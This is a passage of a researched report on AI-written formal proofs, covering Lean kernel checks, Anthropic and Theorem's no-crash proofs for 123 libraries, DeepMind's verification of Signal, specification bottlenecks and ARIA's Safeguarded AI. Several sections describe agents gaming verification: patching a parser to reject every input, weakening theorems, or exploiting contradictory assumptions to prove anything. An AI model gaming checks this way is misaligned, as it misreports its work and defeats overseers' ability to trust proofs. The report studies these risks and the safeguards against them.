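One safeguard is to check each proof with a second kernel written by other people. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging submitted proofs, offers this as an option. If each of two kernels had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a million. But their errors may be related, since both implement the same rules, and an AI system could search for a weakness they share. The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how few invalid ones they accept.

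Another safeguard is to verify the checker. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* presents a SAT checker with a proof that it never accepts a false claim, whatever data the proposer supplies. On 260 ordinary formulas, it took about 2.8 times as long as an unverified program. Users still have to trust Rocq and the tool that translated the checker into an executable program.

### Buzzard's tests for AI-written proofs

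Buzzard's November post sets out questions to ask before accepting a Lean-checked result as correct. He wrote it after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of them with Lean code.

One check is whether the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

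This test is easy for the Fermat proof because the statement takes a few lines and a program confirmed that it matches Mathlib's. The intermediate theorems need separate checks if anyone wants to reuse them. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare some of them with the published papers and found that several of the theorems covered only special cases or used different definitions, though none of the differences established an error.

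The statement of the finite-groups classification is much harder to check. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, while Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would require people to read only a few hundred lines of checker code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. He considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

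Another test is whether the code compiles. The biggest proofs need a large machine to compile. Compiling also carries a risk, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof in a sandbox in case it deleted his files. Necula and Lee's kernel avoided this danger by checking the proof before running any of the producer's code.

Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's proofs would fail his tests. But when he wrote, a month after their release, nobody had yet run all of the tests on many of them.

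## AI-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries

A mathematician can compare a theorem in Lean with the published one, but most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem addressed this by taking specifications from tests that programmers had already written. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these tests, which exercise 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas verifying seL4 had taken 11 person-years.

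### From fuzz test to theorem

A fuzzer feeds a program many semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source libraries. Since a library can't run by itself, its developers write a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Each harness is one entry point. The compiler also adds checks, called sanitisers, that stop the program as soon as it reads outside its memory or does something the C language leaves undefined. Errors that might otherwise go unnoticed show up as crashes.

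Anthropic and Theorem kept the harnesses but replaced the random inputs with a claim about all inputs. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) state the theorem that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program must end normally, with no infinite loop, memory error or failed assertion, however the operating system responds and wherever it puts the program's data. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Software generates the specification from the compiled program, so nobody has to write one for each library.

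The theorem needs a world model that covers the processor and the operating system. The processor part defines how each instruction in RISC-V, an open instruction set, changes the processor's registers and memory. The other part defines what Linux may do. Linux may deny a program's request for more memory, for instance, so the proof has to cover that case too. The model allows only one thread and a fixed amount of memory. The harness, library and supporting code all go into a single file, so the program's behaviour depends only on that file, its input and the modelled system.

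Like the SymCrypt proofs, these proofs treat the input as a symbol instead of a particular string of bytes. Loops need invariants, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the input" for a parser that reads one byte at a time. In machine code, the agent also has to show that no other instruction overwrites the stored position while the loop runs.

### Proving, patching and proving again

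If a library has a bug that its harness can trigger, the theorem is false, so no proof exists. The agent then patches the library, software generates a new specification from the patched program, and the agent tries to prove that one. This process uncovered hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

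Fuzzers would probably never have found some of these defects. Lim and colleagues mention some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and fuzzers mostly try short inputs because these run faster. Suppose a parser reserves 100 bytes of memory per byte of input and stores the total in a 32-bit number. The total overflows at about 43 MB of input, so the parser reserves a few megabytes for more than four gigabytes of data and writes past the end. A proof for all inputs under 64 MB would have to deal with this case. If the parser reserved only 50 bytes per byte of input, the overflow would come at 86 MB, and the theorem would not cover it. Anthropic could raise the limit, but Claude would then have to redo the proof.

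An agent that is allowed to patch the code can easily cheat. A parser that rejects every input never crashes, so the theorem about it is true and has a short proof. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and had every patch logged and audited. The Rocq kernel can't replace the audit, because it confirms only that the patched program doesn't crash. The amount of auditing depends on how many bugs the agent finds and how it fixes them, so longer proofs don't necessarily require more auditing.

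Nobody has to read the proofs. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that once a statement is right, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists. In practice, he says, the proof itself also matters because engineers have to realign it after the code changes, and because a very complicated proof can make a checker use vast amounts of memory. Agents can take over the realignment. The memory problem is a reason to divide the work as Anthropic and Theorem did, with a separate theorem for each program. Their proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, 14 times the length of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but people can check them one program at a time.

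### Why 391 lines of C needed 630,000 lines of proof

Anthropic's proof for one entry point in a JSON parser takes about 630,000 lines to cover 391 lines of C, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio for seL4 is 19 to 1.

Most of the difference comes from what the two figures count. The theorem is about a compiled program, which contains much more than the parser, including start-up code and a memory allocator. The allocator hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. The proof has to cover it because if two parts of the program were given the same block at once, one could corrupt the other's data. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

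A rough calculation suggests that only a small part of this proof is about the parser. The xv6 kernel compiles to about 1.3 instructions per line of source, so the parser's 391 lines would compile to about 500 instructions, or perhaps 2,000 with the sanitisers' checks. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, those 2,000 instructions would need about 66,000 lines, or roughly 170 per line of C. This assumes that the proof is spread evenly over the program, but a parser's loops are probably harder to reason about than most start-up code.

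Two other projects from autumn 2026 produced very long proofs, but about very different things. The xv6 proof by Kaashoek and Zeldovich also covers machine code. Zeldovich worked on the Anthropic study too. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it.

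| Project | Lines of proof or formal code | Code covered | What the proofs concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | 630,000 | 391 lines of C and everything compiled with them | the program never crashes |
| xv6 | 1.6 million | a kernel of 8,725 instructions and programs that run on it | the system does what its specification requires |
| CPython | 613,318 | 4,071 functions | properties of Lean copies of the functions |

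Andrews and Zhang needed about 150 lines per function, including the Lean copies of the C code. This was enough partly because they left out memory bookkeeping and relied on tests to show that the copies behave like the original. Their work still produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

The code beneath a verified program can also have bugs, which is an argument for proving things about machine code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof about zlib had not covered the runtime. Proofs like those for the JSON parser would cover such code, but they would be much longer.

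The proofs still depend on the model of the machine. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the formal RISC-V model they were using. The trusted base for the 123 libraries includes such a model, along with the model of Linux, the theorem statements, the Rocq checker and the computer that runs it. The C compiler is not included, because Claude proved facts about the compiler's output.

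### What the theorems leave out

The theorem covers only what the harness does with the library. Lim and colleagues, fuzzing researchers at the National University of Singapore, illustrate the problem with a small library for reading a stream of data. Its read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly limits each request to the stream's total length. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests another 40, the function copies all 40 even though only 24 remain, reading 16 bytes past the end.

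The library's fuzz harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. On a first read, the total length equals the remaining length, so the harness never crashes and the theorem about it is true. Any program that reads twice can still trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose a different harness that treats its input as a list of calls to the library. One byte might determine whether the harness opens, reads or closes a stream, and the next might set how much it reads. The harness skips calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, since a crash would then be the caller's fault. A proof about this harness covers every program that uses the library properly. The researchers used AI agents to build such harnesses for 29 libraries, checked them by hand and published them as challenges for automated provers.

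These harnesses are harder to prove safe. Three operations can form about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 calls, and the harness allows much longer ones. The agent can't check them one by one, so it needs an invariant that every operation preserves, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the stream". Finding and preserving invariants took up most of the work on seL4. The low cost of the 239 proofs may therefore be partly due to the narrow harnesses, so it isn't a reliable guide to the cost of verifying each library in full.

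The theorems also don't generally establish that a library gives the right answer. A JSON parser that misread every number would pass as long as it didn't crash. Some harnesses do check results, for instance by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing it with the original. A proof that such a harness never fails also shows that decompression restores the original data, but a compressor that left its input unchanged would pass the same check.

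OpenNET describes two further experiments that did concern correct behaviour. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython behaves. CPython has no official description of that kind, so the researchers also compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

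The models leave out programs with several threads, libraries that a program loads while running, and faulty hardware. The restriction to RISC-V matters because most laptops, phones and servers use other processors, which run different machine code compiled from the same source. Claude's bug fixes will reach that code too if the maintainers accept the patches, but anyone who wants the full guarantee on another processor has to trust the compiler or produce another proof.

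### From benchmarks to whole libraries

This ability is recent. The Verina benchmark, published in May 2025, has 189 programming tasks in Lean, and the best model proved fewer than 5 percent of its theorems in a single attempt. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which models had to write both code and proof. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so a model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants, whereas in Lean it has to write much more of the proof.

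Most of these tasks involved short, self-contained functions. Models needed supervision on longer work. When Claude Code was new, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from another verification company, Galois, described an agent that could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

By 2026 researchers were testing agents on existing projects, where a proof may depend on definitions and lemmas spread over many files. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the translation of a whole textbook from Rocq to Lean. *RAIN* (2026) presents a specialised agent for proofs in Rocq projects and argues that connecting a general coding agent to the Rocq checker isn't enough. The work on the 123 libraries also needed more than an agent and a checker, because Theorem first had to supply the models of RISC-V and Linux. The figure of 239 can't be compared with the benchmark percentages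 because it leaves out the targets that Claude failed to prove.

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He also expected demand for verification to grow, since he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

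This forecast has held up well on cost, but there is less evidence so far that ordinary developers have adopted verification. Anthropic and Theorem chose the 123 libraries and did the work themselves, without asking the maintainers for specifications. In Lim and colleagues' account, verification that is as routine as fuzzing is still a vision for the future.

Some engineers use the tools on their own code. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. If this form of verification becomes mainstream, many more programs will have some formal analysis, but few will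 have a proof of everything their users care about.

### How the cost grows with program size

Most of the cost of an AI-written proof is for tokens, including those the agent uses on failed attempts. Lim and colleagues say this cost has to come down, and they list reusing proofs about shared code as another improvement still to make.

Reusing proofs could save a lot of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 239 proofs takes 600,000 lines, of which 500,000 concern start-up code, the allocator and other parts that all the programs share. Proving everything separately takes about 143 million lines. Proving the shared parts once takes 500,000 lines and the rest takes 23.9 million, for a total of 24.4 million, or about 17 percent as many. To reuse a proof about machine code, the agent has to state the theorem in a way that doesn't depend on the code's address, because the same allocator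 can end up at a different address in each program.

Shared code also makes it hard to tell how cost grows. Lim and colleagues say a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and the JSON parser's proof is close to that length. Dividing 180 million lines by 239 gives an average of about 750,000, so some proofs are probably much longer than the typical one. None of these figures relates the length of a proof to the size of the program.

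A comparison of small libraries wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose every program contains 16,000 instructions of shared code, and a library with 2,000 instructions of its own needs 600,000 lines of proof. The table shows what larger libraries would need if proof grew in proportion to the whole program (a = 1 in the cost model with size to the power a) or to its square (a = 2):

| Library's own instructions | Whole program | Proof if a = 1 | Proof if a = 2 |
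|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18,000 | 0.60 million lines | 0.60 million lines |
| 4,000 | 20,000 | 0.67 million | 0.74 million |
| 16,000 | 32,000 | 1.07 million | 1.90 million |
| 160,000 | 176,000 | 5.9 million | 57 million |

When the library doubles in size, the two predictions differ by about 11 percent, which ordinary variation between libraries would hide. They differ by a factor of ten once the library is 80 times as large.

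A fair curve of verification effort against program size would therefore need libraries that range widely in size, the same property proved for each, and a separate count of the work on shared code. The whole xv6 proof has about 183 lines per kernel instruction, roughly five and a half times OpenNET's figure for the libraries, although the kernel is the smaller program. But the xv6 specification requires much more than the absence of crashes, and the proof also covers programs that run on the kernel. Researchers could hold the property fixed in one way by compiling a single library several times, with more of its features switched on each time. The harnesses from Lim and colleagues would allow a second test, in which the library stays the same and the number of permitted operations rises.

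The curve should plot tokens and human time as well as lines, since proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in length, as the Rocq and Lean versions of the xv6 proof do. The same model should be used for every library, because the exponent a depends on how one model performs on programs of different sizes. Running an old and a new model on the same tasks shows d, the rate at which the price of a unit of work is falling.

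Any estimate of how fast verification effort grows also has to include the failures. If Claude failed mainly on the largest or most complex programs, a curve drawn only from its successes would understate that growth. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets it could not prove, so other teams can measure what those targets have in common and how many tokens a later model needs to prove them.

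## The Signal protocol and the cost of specifications

Software could generate the specifications for all 239 entry points because "never crashes" means much the same for every program. A messaging app must also keep messages secret, and somebody has to define secrecy before anyone can prove it. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google did this for libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic implementation.

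### From security goals to machine code

AlphaProof Code has four parts. People guide an AI agent that writes the specifications in Lean, and experts review each one. A formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use, defines how the machine code behaves. A team of prover agents then searches for proofs without human help. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms it against the approved specification. Without the gatekeeper, an agent could cheat by weakening the theorem instead of finding the bug. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to do this.

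The researchers verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up a one-to-one chat and exchange messages. They compiled it with the standard Rust compiler and, as in the work on the 123 libraries, proved theorems about the resulting machine code. As with the fuzz harnesses, the choice of program limits what the theorems cover, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that they do not extend to all of libsignal.

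### What the theorems guarantee

When a chat begins, two phones agree on a shared secret in a handshake called PQXDH, which combines a conventional algorithm with one designed to resist quantum computers. From then on, the Triple Ratchet changes the key with every message. In a ratchet, each phone computes the next key from the current one, using a function that is infeasible to reverse. Someone who steals the fifth key can't work out the fourth, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. The thief could still compute the sixth key, so the phones regularly mix in new secrets. Once they have done this without interference, later messages are safe again, which is called post-compromise security.

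*Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats…* (2026) assumes a strong attacker who may control the network and the servers, and may steal long-term keys or everything stored on one side of the chat. But no single theorem covers every kind of attack. Some proofs are symbolic, which means they treat encryption as unbreakable without the right key. They can't detect information that leaks through the encrypted bytes, such as the length of a message. Others are computational and let the attacker run any feasible calculation on the bytes, but only on a conventional computer. The proof that the handshake stays secret from future quantum computers is purely symbolic. The only result proved for the post-quantum part of the Triple Ratchet is that adding it leaves the protocol no weaker than the older version.

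The theorems also assume that both people already have each other's real identity keys, that each uses one device, and that the basic cryptographic functions meet their specifications. They don't cover key generation, group chats, the servers, or leaks through timing or power use.

To test the specifications, the researchers put two old vulnerabilities back into copies of the code. EconoTimes reports that the agents proved that each copy violated a symbolic security theorem. If the specifications had been so weak that any program met them, the flawed copies would have met them too. A proof that the code is insecure is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. But both bugs were already known, so the test is weak evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

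### Who reads the 26,000 lines

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and people wrote no proofs by hand. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says that trusting a result proved in Lean means trusting only the kernel, so nobody has to read those lines. But the kernel can't check whether the specifications describe secrecy correctly or whether the machine model matches a real processor. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats…* reports about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions and about 8,000 lines for the machine model.

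The table shows how long one person would need to read each part at two invented speeds:

| Part | Lines | Hours at 100 lines an hour | Hours at 20 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and definitions | 18,000 | 180 | 900 |
| Model of AArch64 machine code | 8,000 | 80 | 400 |
| Proofs | 6.5 million | 65,000 | 325,000 |

Reading the trusted lines would take between six and a half weeks and about seven and a half months of full-time work. Five people finished the proof work in four weeks, or 20 person-weeks, so at the slower reading speed, reading the specification and the machine model would take longer than producing the proofs did. The reading also needs at least two kinds of expert, since few people know both cryptography and the details of Arm processors. A government or company that didn't want to rely on DeepMind's reviewers would have to pay for another reading.

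The machine model needs to be read only once because it can serve any AArch64 program, but that doesn't save much if each program needs a long specification of its own. If ten protocols each required 18,000 lines, people would have to read 188,000 lines instead of 260,000, a saving of 28 percent. The saving might be larger, because the protocols would probably share some definitions of secrecy.

Other projects divide the labour similarly. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how AI agents write and repair proofs for a widely used compression library. The agents may propose changes to a specification, but people approve every change to a specification or model before the agents update the other proofs to match. Human work therefore continues as long as the specifications keep changing.

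### When proofs are cheap

In April 2026, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* still described the human effort of constructing proofs as the constant bottleneck in verification. By the end of September, Tolmach and Klaus thought the bottleneck had moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. A simple calculation supports their view. If specification and modelling make up a tenth of a project's cost, free proofs can make the project at most ten times cheaper, and any further saving has to come from specification and modelling.

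AI can also write specifications, but the evidence that Tolmach and Klaus collect suggests it is much less reliable at this than at proof. One agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean statements that compiled 89.5 percent of the time, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another study, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for matching the code.

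Two of the failures were easy to miss. Researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a distributed database, implements Raft, a method by which several computers agree on a shared record. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's implementation. A model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, had a subtler error. In the real program, a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model kept votes in a set, so if a server voted for A and then switched to B, both votes stayed.

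Having a second AI system review the first one's work helps only partly. When researchers had language models judge AI-written specifications for Verus, the models missed a quarter of the failures. Such rates may improve quickly, as rates for proofs did. But the kernel checks a proof-writing agent's every attempt exactly, and specifications have no comparable check because what people want them to capture is often not written down.

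### A correct sort that scrambles a conversation

Heiser's final sorting specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain each item exactly as often as the input does. The specification is complete for a list of numbers, but it can be too weak for other data.

Suppose an engineer reuses this specification in a messaging app that sorts messages by the minute they were sent. The input contains three messages, in the order they arrived:

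1. 9:01, "Dinner at six?"
2. 9:01, "Sorry, seven."
3. 9:00, "Hello."

A program that returns "Hello", "Sorry, seven" and "Dinner at six?" meets the specification, because the times are in ascending order and each message appears once. But the recipient will read the correction before the invitation and arrive an hour early. If five people's messages arrive in the same minute, the specification allows 120 different orders, only one of which is right.

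The missing requirement, that messages with equal times keep their original order, takes one more line to write. A reviewer could easily overlook it, because the specification is the standard one and was complete for numbers. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to know that the app rounds times to the minute and that people care about the order of a conversation. The work a specification requires therefore includes finding out what the program is for, as well as the time spent reading.

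### Errors outside the theorem

A specification can be correct and still not cover the code that fails. Ten AI agents wrote a verified version of zlib in Lean, with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes asking Claude to look for faults in it, with the theorems removed so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the zlib code itself.

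They did find the overflow in the Lean runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes and kept the total in a 64-bit number, which returns to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a file specifies a size of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the total comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. Every Lean program that allocated such arrays relied on the same function.

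The fuzzers also crashed the part of the program that opens ZIP archives. One file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program accepted that figure and ran out of memory. Nobody had stated a theorem about that part, so no proof was at fault.

A proof about machine code, like the one for Signal, would have covered the runtime. Testing takes less work and can also find errors outside a theorem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written security software that has to pass automatic proofs, published test cases, checks for timing leaks and trial connections to established programs such as OpenSSL. A program that makes the same mistake when it encrypts and when it decrypts can satisfy a theorem about recovering the original message, but it will fail to communicate with OpenSSL.

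### One specification for a whole class of tasks

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that people don't need to write a new specification for every task. Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries, proposes that people instead review a specification generator, a program that produces the right specification for any task of a certain kind. If the generator is correct, the amount of human review doesn't grow with the number of tasks of that kind.

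Translation is the simplest case, because the original program already defines what the translation should do. Theorem tested the idea on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook whose definitions and theorems exist as Rocq code. The process has five steps:

1. The generator reads the Rocq code and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent translates the code into Lean.
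3. A conversion tool turns the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in one language.
4. The agent proves that the two versions are equivalent.
5. A grader confirms that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and relies on no extra assumptions.

Theorem's engineers had to define "equivalent" carefully. Two types of data are equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without loss. But this definition makes all true logical statements equivalent, so "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The engineers therefore required the parts of the two statements to correspond as well. They also had to stop agents from exploiting assumptions in the source. If the Rocq code assumes that real numbers exist, an agent could define the real numbers in Lean as an empty set. The assumptions would then contradict each other, and the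 agent could prove any translation correct.

People need to find such loopholes only once for each generator, but any loophole they miss affects every specification that generator produces.

### Fifteen hours of human work

AI agents translated 1,237 of the textbook's 1,276 statements, or 97 percent, and proved the translations correct without help. Six of the remaining 39 were very hard and blocked the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then completed the rest.

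Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 person-years and that verification was more than 350 times faster. This figure is rough because it relies on a historical median of 2,558 verified lines per person-year, from projects such as seL4 and CompCert that were probably harder per line than a textbook. The 15 hours also leave out the work of building the generator, the grader and the agents' tools.

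Some of the human work also grew with the number of statements. Nobody had to write specifications for individual statements, but about one statement in 200 still needed a human proof, which took two and a half hours. At the same rate, 100,000 statements would take nearly 1,200 hours. Better provers should reduce this number, since these hours went into proofs, the part of verification where the effort required has been falling fastest.

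### Why the agents needed modules

Over 90 percent of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61 others. When Theorem asked a model to translate and verify a statement together with everything it depended on, the success rate fell by a factor of about three with each additional dependency, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded.

The engineers then gave the agents the earlier statements already translated and verified, so each task consisted of one new statement. Suppose an agent has a one-in-three chance of success with each statement, independent of the others. If it attempted ten statements together, it would succeed about once in 3^10, or 59,049, attempts. If it attempted them one at a time and kept each success, it would need about three attempts per statement, or 30 in total. The work would then grow linearly with the number of statements rather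 than exponentially.

Heiser predicted that modules would bring a similar saving for people, though the growth in his case was quadratic. Both savings depend on someone dividing the system into small parts with clear boundaries. The textbook was already divided this way for teaching. Even there, the agents found long statements much harder than short ones. Theorem rated 93 percent of statements with two to four new lines of code as easy, compared with 50 percent of those with 14 to 16 lines and none with 20 or more. An AI proposer that writes large, entangled modules would lose most of the benefit.

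### Tasks without a generic specification

Theorem names translation, optimisation, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and parallelisation as suitable tasks. In all of them, an existing program defines the right answer. Avoiding crashes also has a generic specification, though a weak one. Other tasks require somebody to decide what the right answer is:

| Task | Source of the specification | What people must review |
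|---|---|---|
| Translate a program or make it faster | the existing program | the definition of equivalence, once |
| Show that a library never crashes | the compiled program | the machine model once, and each harness |
| Design a secure messaging protocol | security experts | the definitions of secrecy and of the attacker |
| Add a feature that changes what users see | designers and users | the new behaviour |

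If engineers translated libsignal into another language, a generator could supply the specification, but it couldn't have supplied the definition of post-compromise security. A translation proved equivalent to the original would also have the original's faults. If engineers translated one of the copies with an old vulnerability restored, the translation would pass verification with the vulnerability intact.

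Theorem responds that new tasks become less common as software grows, because many new features are variations on old ones. If engineers add a cache to a database, for example, the specification is mostly that every query returns the same result as before. This seems right for much routine engineering, although Theorem's evidence comes from one textbook and one kind of task.

Even so, total human review would still grow with the amount of new behaviour. Suppose AI systems complete 1,000 tasks a year, a tenth of them need a new specification, and each specification takes ten hours to review. People then spend 1,000 hours a year on review, compared with 10,000 if they reviewed every task. If the number of tasks rises to 100,000 and the share of new ones stays the same, review takes 100,000 hours. To keep review at 1,000 hours, the share would have to fall to one task in a thousand. That is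 conceivable for software that mostly rebuilds earlier software, but less so for systems that act in the physical world, where no earlier program defines what counts as safe.

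## Safeguarded AI and models of the physical world

Before anyone can verify a plan for a physical machine, someone has to describe the machine's surroundings and decide what counts as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues include both tasks in their design for guaranteed safe AI.

Suppose an AI system decides how long to charge a large battery that stores power for the electricity grid. The specification requires that the battery never gets hotter than 50 degrees, and the world model describes how charging heats it. The verifier looks for a proof that a proposed charging plan keeps the battery at or below 50 degrees in every case the model allows. A gatekeeper passes the plan to the charger only if the verifier finds a proof.

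To give the guarantee, the verifier need only prove that the probability of a violation is below some limit, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose through public deliberation. But they say the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine several kinds, such as a strict model of its own sensors and a loose one of the people around it. For people, the paper suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to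 cover every one.

They also expect reuse to reduce the work of verification. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new AI system, but could check each one against the same world model and specification. A battery, for example, heats up the same way whichever system plans its charging. If all domains were like this, more capable AI systems wouldn't require more work on the world model.

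### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backed the idea with a £59 million programme. Its first director was David Dalrymple, one of two lead authors on the guaranteed safe AI paper. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out to show that an AI controller or planning tool with proven safety limits could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow domain. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating channels in 5G phone networks.

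AI assistants of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model, and people would review every change, much as programmers review code. Other AI systems would search for proofs. Training would produce a controller that was easy to verify, possibly using the failures the verifier found as extra training examples. One sample specification requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The world model therefore also has to cover what happens if the controller does nothing.

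Dalrymple wanted early applications in domains that scientists already understood and could measure well. The domains could have many components but had to be "predictable in principle", meaning that small initial differences don't grow until they dominate the outcome. His longer list of possible areas still included weather prediction, where small differences do grow. The criteria excluded most of the hardest modelling problems, so even complete success would have been evidence mainly about well-understood systems.

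In its call for physical applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. ARIA also offered an £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, to one organisation that would host all the machine-learning research.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant. Dalrymple explains why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November. Each of the last four or five leading AI models had exceeded his expectations, so he thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities he had wanted the grant to fund. He had already told colleagues that he would probably not choose a winner.

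ARIA then dropped the second phase of physical applications. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the first-phase projects will finish but new work will focus on cybersecurity. The physical applications were meant to show a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. In planning them, ARIA had assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, but it concluded that AI progress had proved this assumption false.

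Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her new thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* and published in May 2026, moved the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking models and proofs. It adds that international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity was urgent because AI was getting better at attacks, and Dalrymple had pointed out that results come much faster in information technology. For the 2026 call, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now invites further proposals from builders on a rolling basis.

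These reasons do not include a failed attempt to verify a controller for a power grid. ARIA dropped the second phase before anyone could find out whether this could be done, so the change of direction is weak evidence that physical systems are intractable. But the programme has also not yet tested its original claim about them. Cybersecurity suits existing methods better because a program's environment is mostly a processor and an operating system, which engineers designed and documented.

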